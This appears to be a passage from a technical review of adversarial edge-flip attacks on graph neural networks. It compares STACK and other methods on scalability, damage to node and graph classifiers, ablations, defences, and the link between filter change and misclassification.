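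So the attacker could find the addition or deletion with the highest L2 among all the pairs in Cora-ML with about as many comparisons as STACK makes, each taking a few operations instead of thousands. The search would use the true L2, which avoids the first-order estimate's bias against deletions. The score would still miss some effects, but these misses would no longer be mixed up with errors in the search. On a graph with a million nodes and five million edges, each flip would take at most 11 million comparisons for additions, and the search would need a few hundred megabytes of memory.

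### Graphs with millions of nodes

The attacks that have reached this scale use a model. Geisler and colleagues ran PRBCD on Products, a network of about 2.4 million nodes, with one budget for the whole graph. The main obstacle was the victim model, because training a three-layer GCN alone used about 30 GB of the 32 GB on their graphics card. The full adjacency matrix would have taken 24 TB. On the arXiv graph, training a model for 500 rounds and attacking it for another 500 took less than two minutes on a card with 11 GB.

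Attacking one node at a time made it possible to handle a larger graph, Papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers whose full adjacency matrix would take up 49 petabytes. The attacked model, PPRGo, averages over the nodes visited most often by a random walk that starts at the target and regularly returns to it. When the attacker changes only the target's incoming edges, a short formula updates these visiting frequencies. The amount of computation then depends on the size of the block and the number of nodes in the average, but not on the size of the graph. One round took less than ten seconds.

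Earlier attacks had already handled large graphs by restricting themselves to a single target. Geisler and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack handled a network of financial transactions with 2.5 million nodes, but was limited to one deletion near the target. SGA, the attack proposed in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, uses only a subgraph around the target. On Products, SGA could still need more than 11 GB of memory when the surrogate model used three propagation steps, and typically needed more than 32 GB with four.

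Model-free attacks should scale to large graphs more easily, because they don't have to run or train a victim model. The random-walk column sum (RWCS) needs only $L$ passes over the edges. On Papers100M, which has about 1.6 billion edges, two passes would take a few billion operations, although the edge list alone fills 32 GB. But some model-free attacks still need a lot of computation, such as STACK, which has to compute eigenvectors. Attacks that need no labels can be slow too. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents an attack that creates its own labels by clustering the nodes, then trains a surrogate on them. Finding these labels takes $O(n^3)$ operations, and computing the gradients takes time proportional to $n^2$.

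Measured running times are only comparable if they include the same stages. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* therefore times surrogate training, preparation and the attack separately. Among the gradient-based attacks it tested, GOttack was the fastest on Cora and Citeseer, and SGA was the fastest on PubMed. PRBCD, whose main saving is in memory, was not the fastest on any of the datasets. A model-free attack skips surrogate training, but the initial decomposition in STACK or GF-Attack should be counted as preparation, because leaving it out would make these attacks look faster than they are.

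The table compares how the computational resources each method needs grow, ignoring constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $m$ is the number of edges, and $b$ is PRBCD's block size.

| Method | Numbers to store | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient method on the filter change, $k=1$ | $n^2$ | $n^2$ per step |
| Prob-PGD | $n^2$ | $n^2$ times the number of features per step |
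| SPAC | $n^2$ | A decomposition ($n^3$) per step |
| PRBCD | $n+m+b$, plus the victim's own memory | One run of the victim, with gradients, per step |
| GF-Attack | $n^2$ for a full decomposition | One decomposition, then 128 estimates for each pair that includes the target |
| Attack on DeepWalk | $n^2$ | One decomposition, then $n$ estimates per candidate |
| STACK | $n^2$ | One decomposition, plus one per restart; for each flip, $n$ estimates per candidate and a check that takes $n^3$ directly or $n^2$ by updating |
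| L2 from degrees, $k=1$ | $n+m$ | At most about $n+m$ comparisons per flip |
| RWCS | $n+m$ | $L$ passes over the edges |
| TANDIS | $n+m$, plus two networks | Training both networks once, then one run of the second per flip |
| PEANUT | $n$ times the number of classes, plus the new edges | One query, then $n$ times the square of the number of classes |

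## How much damage do these attacks do, and when does a large change cause no errors?

Xu and colleagues tested STACK on node classification with three victim models: a GCN, label propagation, and node2vec followed by a simple classifier. They used Cora-ML, Citeseer, Polblogs and the telecom network, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing. The attacker could flip 10% of the edges, or 798 flips on Cora-ML, 375 on Citeseer and 1,671 on Polblogs. According to the notes published with their code, they retrained the victims on the altered graph, so these are poisoning attacks.

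The table gives the fall in macro-F1 in per cent, as the mean and standard deviation over ten trials. PGD is the projected gradient method. The white-box attack also uses PGD, but it maximises the loss of a GCN, so its results against the other two victims measure how well flips chosen for a GCN transfer.

| Network and victim | Clean macro-F1 | Random flips | PGD on the filter change | STACK | White-box attack on a GCN |
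|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.82 | 1.97 ± 0.8 | 4.22 ± 0.6 | 5.27 ± 0.3 | 11.36 ± 0.5 |
| Cora-ML, node2vec | 0.79 | 6.37 ± 1.8 | 5.33 ± 1.8 | 8.29 ± 1.0 | 1.43 ± 0.9 |
| Cora-ML, label propagation | 0.80 | 4.10 ± 1.3 | 4.28 ± 1.6 | 7.13 ± 0.9 | 1.05 ± 1.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.66 | 2.02 ± 0.6 | 2.14 ± 0.9 | 3.98 ± 0.5 | 6.42 ± 0.6 |
| Citeseer, node2vec | 0.60 | 7.47 ± 2.3 | 5.26 ± 1.9 | 9.32 ± 2.6 | 0.12 ± 1.0 |
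| Citeseer, label propagation | 0.64 | 6.70 ± 2.0 | 5.14 ± 1.9 | 8.16 ± 0.9 | 2.47 ± 1.2 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 0.96 | 1.91 ± 1.5 | 2.35 ± 1.8 | 5.32 ± 1.1 | 3.88 ± 1.1 |
| Polblogs, node2vec | 0.95 | 3.01 ± 0.7 | 2.49 ± 0.6 | 3.79 ± 0.5 | 2.13 ± 0.4 |
| Polblogs, label propagation | 0.96 | 4.99 ± 0.7 | 4.15 ± 0.8 | 6.14 ± 0.7 | 2.28 ± 0.5 |
| Telecom, GCN | 0.80 | 1.90 ± 1.4 | 2.89 ± 1.0 | 4.24 ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 1.0 |
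| Telecom, node2vec | 0.76 | 4.95 ± 1.9 | 5.85 ± 1.6 | 6.88 ± 1.6 | 1.01 ± 0.9 |
| Telecom, label propagation | 0.75 | 4.04 ± 1.9 | 5.03 ± 1.1 | 5.97 ± 1.5 | 1.57 ± 0.9 |

The percentages appear to be relative to the clean score, since the preprint describes comparable figures that way. If so, the GCN's score on Cora-ML falls by 5.27%, from 0.82 to about 0.78.

STACK did more damage than every other model-free attack in all twelve cases. Xu and colleagues report an average fall of 6.4% in the preprint's abstract, which matches the average for the nine cases without the telecom network. They report 5.5% in the published abstract, although the twelve cases in the published table average 6.2%.

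### How much of the damage would random flips do?

On the three public networks, random flips lowered macro-F1 by 4.3% on average, about two thirds of the 6.4% drop from STACK. The telecom network is best left out of such averages because its budget would have used up nearly all of STACK's reported candidates. STACK's advantage depends heavily on the model attacked. It did 2.5 times as much damage as random flips to the GCN, but only 1.4 times as much to label propagation and 1.3 times to node2vec. The GCN is also the model that uses the symmetric filter, for which the spectral bound holds.

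Some of these differences could be due to chance. For node2vec on Citeseer, STACK's lead over random flips is 1.85 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if the trials were independent. Against the GCN, the lead is several times its standard error on each of the three networks.

The other baselines are weak, which makes STACK look better than it should. Xu and colleagues compared it with three rules that choose pairs of central nodes, with Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on DeepWalk, and with GF-Attack. These five methods beat random flips in only four of 60 comparisons. GF-Attack was again at a disadvantage, because it is a single-target attack and the test covered the whole network. The centrality rules select the opposite kind of node from STACK, which tends to choose nodes of low centrality.

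In the preprint, Xu and colleagues therefore reversed these rules. Against label propagation, the reversed rules came close to STACK. On Polblogs, choosing pairs with low eigenvector centrality lowered macro-F1 by 5.92%, compared with 6.14% for STACK. On Citeseer, choosing pairs with low total degree lowered it by 7.66%, compared with 8.16% for STACK. Against the GCN, however, STACK did 1.4 to 2.3 times as much damage as the best reversed rule. Against node2vec, the reversed rules did worse than random flips in eight of nine comparisons, so a preference for low-degree nodes cannot explain STACK's results there.

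### Which parts of STACK matter?

Comparing STACK's variants shows roughly where its lead over random flips comes from. Over the nine public cases, the variant that scores all candidates once, on the clean graph, lowered macro-F1 by 4.8% on average. This was only half a point more than random flips, and in three cases the variant did slightly worse than them. Rescoring after each flip raised the average drop to 5.6%, and adding restarts raised it to 6.4%. The score therefore contributes little unless STACK updates it after each flip.

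The choice of objective mattered mainly for the GCN. The preprint compares STACK's objective with two alternatives, $\mathcal L_1^*$ and $\mathcal L_2^*$. Against the GCN, the alternatives lowered macro-F1 by 2.1% and 2.3% on average, barely more than random flips, while STACK lowered it by 4.9%. Against node2vec, the alternatives lowered it by 6.8% and 6.9%, close to STACK's 7.1%.

Xu and colleagues also say that adding the spectral bound to Nettack raised the misclassification rate by 4.18% on average. This is also a relative increase, equivalent to the two extra errors among 90 nodes.

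### Do fractional edges explain the weakness of PGD?

PGD maximises the filter change directly, yet STACK did more damage in every case. Xu and colleagues say this is probably because PGD relaxes whole edges to fractions. Their white-box results are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the white-box attack relaxes edges in the same way and still did more damage than STACK against the GCN on three of the four networks. SPAC also uses fractional flips and did more damage than random flips in all its own tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the attacker makes only a few flips, a gradient method can find effective ones even if it reaches only a local optimum.

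Fractions can still be a problem for this particular score, because the filter change distorts the value of partial flips at low-degree nodes. But the preprint's settings suggest another cause, which is that the search may hardly have moved. On Cora-ML, the step size started at 0.0002 and shrank over 500 rounds:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{499}\frac{0.0002}{1+0.2\,i}\approx 0.0047$$

The slope of the filter change with respect to any one flip is at most 2, and the projection never raises a fraction. So if the search took plain gradient steps, no fraction could have risen by more than 0.01 over the whole run, or about 0.05 on Citeseer and Polblogs. The preprint squares the score, which multiplies the slope by twice the current filter change, but that factor is small near the clean graph.

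A search that moves so little mostly ranks pairs by their slopes near the starting point. This resembles the variant of STACK that scores each candidate once, and the two had similar results against the GCN: 4.22% and 4.03% on Cora-ML, 2.14% and 2.63% on Citeseer, and 2.35% and 3.06% on Polblogs. A fair test of Xu and colleagues' explanation would rerun PGD with larger steps and compare its filter change with STACK's. If PGD changed the filter more but still did less damage, the problem would be the score.

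### Knowing the victim model is not always an advantage

The white-box attack did worse than random flips in all eight cases where the victim was not a GCN, the model the attack assumed. The largest gap was for node2vec on Citeseer, where the white-box attack lowered macro-F1 by 0.12% and random flips lowered it by 7.47%.

It is unclear why the damage was so small. The attack may have concentrated its flips around a few nodes, so that most random walks never reached them. Random rounding can also leave part of the budget unused. Counting the flips and the nodes they touched would help decide between these explanations.

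On Polblogs the white-box attack lowered the GCN's macro-F1 by 3.88%, less than STACK's 5.32%, so the white-box results don't set an upper limit on the damage to the GCN. An attacker with full access could also run STACK, retrain a copy of the GCN on each altered graph and keep the more harmful graph. The gap between STACK and the best possible attack could therefore be larger than the table shows on any of these networks.

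### Classifying whole graphs

The graph-classification tests used two sets of protein graphs, and the attacker could flip 20% of the edges in each graph. The victim models were GIN and Diffpool, a GNN that repeatedly merges groups of nodes until it can represent the whole graph by one vector. The table again gives the fall in macro-F1 in per cent.

| | Random flips | Highest eigenvector centrality | Attack on DeepWalk | PGD on the filter change | STACK |
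|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, GIN | 9.05 | 8.00 | 13.44 | 9.49 | 13.53 |
| Proteins, Diffpool | 24.13 | 11.03 | 12.71 | 14.53 | 24.88 |
| Enzymes, GIN | 32.76 | 40.25 | 38.76 | 35.63 | 39.90 |
| Enzymes, Diffpool | 38.09 | 17.74 | 13.55 | 20.32 | 39.62 |

The 29.5% fall reported in the abstract is the average of STACK's four results. Random flips average 26.0%, so they did nearly nine tenths as much damage without any method for choosing edges. Against Diffpool, STACK beat random flips by only 0.75 and 1.53 points. Xu and colleagues say that their method was 2.65% better than other methods on average, but its average lead over the best competing method in each case was 0.5 points. They report no standard deviations, so readers can't tell whether leads this small are more than noise.

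The clean scores are also missing, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A fall of 40% could take a model from 0.60 to 0.36 or from 0.30 to 0.18. Some of the attacked models also had very little training. According to the preprint, Diffpool trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) on Proteins, and GIN trained for ten. The damage to such models may be weak evidence of how much the attacks would damage fully trained ones.

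Against Diffpool, the centrality rules, PGD and the attack on DeepWalk did far less damage than random flips on both datasets, and the gap is too large to dismiss as noise. Random flips spread over the whole graph, while rules based on centrality keep choosing the same few nodes. If Diffpool's groups depend on edges throughout the graph, spreading the flips could matter more than choosing each one well. STACK's candidates are random, so its flips may also be somewhat spread out.

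Restarts raised the damage to GIN by 0.7 points on Proteins and 2.4 points on Enzymes. For Diffpool, they made almost no difference on Proteins and lowered the damage slightly on Enzymes, from 40.18% to 39.62%.

### Do defences help?

Xu and colleagues tested three defences for the GCN on Cora-ML. EdgeDrop randomly removes edges during training. The Jaccard defence deletes edges between nodes whose features have little in common, and the SVD defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. The table gives the fall in macro-F1 in per cent.

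| Defence | PGD on the filter change | STACK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.27 |
| EdgeDrop | 6.04 | 7.11 |
| Jaccard | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| SVD | 3.47 | 4.02 |

SVD reduced STACK's damage by about a quarter and Jaccard reduced it by about a tenth, while EdgeDrop increased it by a third. One possible reason for the increase is that a node with few edges depends more on a false neighbour when EdgeDrop removes one of its real ones.

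The Jaccard defence had a surprisingly weak effect. STACK doesn't use features, so it should often join papers on unrelated subjects, and this defence is designed to remove such edges. Perhaps the defence deleted only edges between papers with almost no words in common, or it removed many of the false edges but also enough real ones to cancel the benefit.

A fuller test would also report each defended model's score on the clean graph and the damage from random flips. A defence that halves the damage is of little use if it lowers accuracy more than the attack does. If SVD also reduced the damage from random flips by a quarter, it would be protecting against noise in general rather than STACK in particular.

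These results can't show how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who knew about it, because in the strict black-box setting the attacker makes the same flips whatever the defence. Foth and colleagues argue that realistic estimates of robustness require adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the model they target.

### What macro-F1 leaves out

Macro-F1 can fall even when the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a model classifies 200 nodes, 100 from each of two classes, and gets 20 wrong in each class. Precision (the share of nodes assigned to a class that belong there), recall (the share of a class's nodes that the model finds) and macro-F1 are all 0.80. If the model instead makes all 40 errors by assigning class B nodes to class A, average recall stays at 0.80 and average precision rises to 0.86, but macro-F1 falls to 0.79.

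On Cora-ML, the altered graphs also seem to have made the GCN favour some classes over others, as well as causing more errors. In the preprint's detailed results, STACK lowered the GCN's average precision by 3.43% and average recall by 4.05%, both less than the 5.27% fall in macro-F1. Random flips lowered the three measures by 0.55%, 1.15% and 1.97% respectively.

Some entries in those detailed results must be wrong. One lists an 81% rise in the GCN's average recall on Citeseer after flips between high-degree nodes, with a standard deviation of 245. But the clean recall was 0.64, so it could not have risen by more than 56%. A single wrong value among the ten trials would produce both the impossible average and the large standard deviation. A similar error affects the recall figure for the attack on DeepWalk when the victim was label propagation on Polblogs. Neither error seems to have affected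 the macro-F1 figures.

### A large change without errors

Xu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.9 between the filter change and the spectral bound, but no correlation between either score and the damage. A high score may not mean much damage, for two reasons. A large change in the filter may change the output only slightly, as the four-node path showed and as Kenlay and colleagues found with their bounds, and a large change in the output may cause no errors.

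Take five nodes that all belong to class A. A trained model gives each one a number, and assigns it to class A if the number is positive and to class B if it is negative. The outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 3, so the model classifies all five correctly. The loss of a node with output $z$ is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which is small when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. Here are four possible effects of an attack:

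| Effect of the attack | Size of the output change | Average loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 rises to 6 | 3.0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 3 falls to 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 both fall to −0.1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 0.1 falls to −5 | 5.1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The attack that causes the most errors makes by far the smallest change. Raising 3 to 6 only makes the model more confident in the right class. Lowering 3 to 0.5 moves the node toward the decision boundary at 0, but the node started too far away to cross it. Lowering 0.1 to −5 causes one error, but nearly all of that change only makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

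The output change does limit how many errors are possible. To cause an error, the attack must move a node by at least its distance from the boundary, called its margin. If the margins in increasing order are $m_1, m_2, \dots$, an attack that causes $r$ errors must change the output by at least

$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2+\dots+m_r^2}$$

In the example, two errors need a change of at least 0.22 and three need 0.55, so a change of 0.36 can cause at most two errors. With fixed weights, the filter change limits the output change, so a small enough filter change guarantees no errors, but even a very large one may cause none.

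A higher loss also doesn't always mean more errors. The attack with two errors has a lower loss than the one that moves 3 to 0.5 and causes none. Ma, Ding and Mei's attack likewise kept raising a GCN's loss after the number of errors had stopped growing. A model-based attacker can reduce this problem by choosing a loss that levels off when the margin is large, whether positive or negative. Foth and colleagues do this by passing the margin through the hyperbolic tangent. In the example, lowering 0.1 to −5 raises the ordinary loss about 18 times as much as causing the two errors does. With the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio is 2.2.

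An attacker who has only the edges can't make this correction, because it requires knowing which nodes are near the decision boundary and which are already misclassified. The same difficulty may explain why random flips harmed the GIN on MUTAG more than Zhang and colleagues' attack did.

### Why similar neighbours matter

In many networks, linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, a property called homophily. It helps to explain which flips cause errors. Take a model that averages over each node and its neighbours once, and let $d$ be a node's degree, counting the self-loop, and $z$ its output. Adding an edge to a node with value $x$ changes the output by

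$$\frac{x-z}{d+1}$$

The change in the node's row of the filter has size $1/\sqrt{d(d+1)}$. This size depends on the degree $d$ but not on $x$ or $z$, so it is the same for a harmless edge and a harmful one.

Suppose a node of class A has $d=4$ and an output of 1. Linking it to another node with value 1 leaves its output at 1, while linking it to a class B node with value −1 lowers its output to 0.6, which is still correct. Linking a class A node with $d=2$ and an output of 0.3 to the same class B node would lower its output to −0.13. The two outputs change by similar amounts, 0.40 and 0.43, but only the second node is misclassified.

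Deletions can be even less harmful. Cutting a node off from neighbours that share its value changes the filter a lot but leaves the node's output unchanged, as on the four-node path. The isolated node keeps its own features, which may be enough for a GCN to classify it correctly, whereas label propagation has no neighbours to take a label from. In their experiments with a gradient attack, Kenlay and colleagues discarded any altered graph that contained an isolated node.

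Homophily also makes random flips a strong baseline. In a sparse network, nearly all pairs of nodes are unlinked, so random flips mostly add edges. With seven classes of equal size, a rough model of Cora-ML, about 86% of these new edges would join different classes. Suppose 80% of the original edges join nodes of the same class. Adding 10% more edges at random would lower this share to 74%, while an attacker who knew every label and added only edges between classes would lower it to 73%. With two classes, as in Polblogs, the figures would be 77% and 73%, so knowing the labels would help an attacker more.

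An attacker without labels could also use clusters of nodes, which serve as labels in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, to estimate whether a new edge would join nodes from different classes.

The budget also limits the damage. If the 798 flips on Cora-ML fall at random, about 57% of the nodes neither gain nor lose an edge. Flips elsewhere can still affect these nodes through their neighbours or retraining, but much less directly. The GCN also uses the words in each paper, while node2vec and label propagation use only the edges. This may be why random flips hurt the GCN least on the citation networks, but it can't be the only reason, because they also hurt it least on Polblogs, where the nodes have no features.

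### Newer models and other kinds of network

Foth and colleagues attacked trained graph transformers, without retraining them, on one node-classification dataset and three graph-classification datasets. In some cases the transformers were more fragile than ordinary GNNs. Training on attacked graphs made the transformers much more robust, and it helped them more than it helped ordinary GNNs.

These were white-box attacks, and Foth and colleagues reported the strongest of nine for each budget. That is a sensible way to look for a model's weaknesses, but a strict black-box attacker has to choose one attack without seeing its effect, so consistency matters more than an occasional high score. Choosing the pairs with the highest eigenvector centrality did the most damage to GIN on Enzymes but the least on Proteins, whereas STACK was first or a close second on both datasets.

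That consistency comes only from homophilous networks (Cora-ML, Citeseer and Polblogs). In a heterophilous network, linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, and a model may learn to treat a neighbour's class as evidence that a node belongs to a different one. Adding an edge within a class could then do more harm than adding one between classes. STACK does not use labels, so it would choose the same flips in either kind of network if the edges were the same.
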